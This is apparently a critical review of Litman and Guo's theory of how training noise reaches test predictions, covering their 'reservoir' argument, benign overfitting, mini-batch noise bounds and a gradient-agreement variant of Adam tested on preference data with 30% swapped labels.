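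Litman and Guo prove that the reservoir has no effect on any test prediction. Training changes test outputs only by moving the weights, and an error pattern in the reservoir never moves them. The proof covers networks whose outputs vary smoothly with their weights, even if the features change greatly during training. For squared loss, they also prove that a linear map, which depends on the training run, takes the changes in training outputs exactly to the changes in test outputs.

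Noise in the reservoir is noise that training has not fitted. A model that reaches zero training error on noisy labels has removed its error in every direction, so no noise remains in the reservoir. Litman and Guo nevertheless describe benign overfitting as noise that is in the reservoir at interpolation.

In the junk-features example, under gradient flow from zero, errors in the five informative directions shrink as e^(−1.01t) and errors in the other directions as e^(−0.01t). At t = 5, the model has learned more than 99% of the signal but fitted only about 5% of the noise in the other directions. By t = 1,000, it has fitted practically all of the noise. The test risk is close to 1 at both times, at first partly because most of the noise is still unfitted, and later because the fitted noise barely affects predictions on fresh inputs.

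Litman and Guo's framework includes a formula for how much fitted noise adds to test error. When the network behaves like a linear model, the added error is σ² times a sum over directions that compares the effect on test outputs with the effect on training outputs. Per test input, it is about 0.0005σ² in the junk-features example, but with only twice as many junk inputs as examples, it is about σ² and the overfitting is harmful. The reservoir is empty in both cases, so the harm depends on the size of the sum, which Litman and Guo do not prove is small. For linear regression, the benign overfitting theorem uses the effective ranks to determine when it is small.

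In one of the paper's simulations, test error rises in proportion to this quantity when the model interpolates pure noise. The paper presents this as proof that the noise is confined to the reservoir, but noise that did not affect predictions on any test input would not raise the test error.

They argue that random mini-batches help with noise in the signal channel. A real signal pushes the weights the same way in every batch, so its effect grows in proportion to training time T. Noise pushes them in varying directions, and its effect is at most of order T/√n + √(ηT/B), where η is the step size and B the batch size. The result assumes that replacing two training examples barely changes the relevant gradients. The argument is also cleanest when each batch is independent of the earlier ones, but this independence is lost once training reuses the same data, which it usually must do to fit noisy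 labels.

The theory also leads to a modified version of Adam that updates a weight only if the gradients of different examples agree well enough. Litman and Guo used it to fine-tune a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on human preferences, after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in 30% of the pairs. Accuracy on clean pairs was 0.641, compared with 0.566 for a standard version of Adam. The rule is designed to keep the model from fitting noise, so this result suggests that it helps avoid overfitting but does not explain why overfitting can be harmless.
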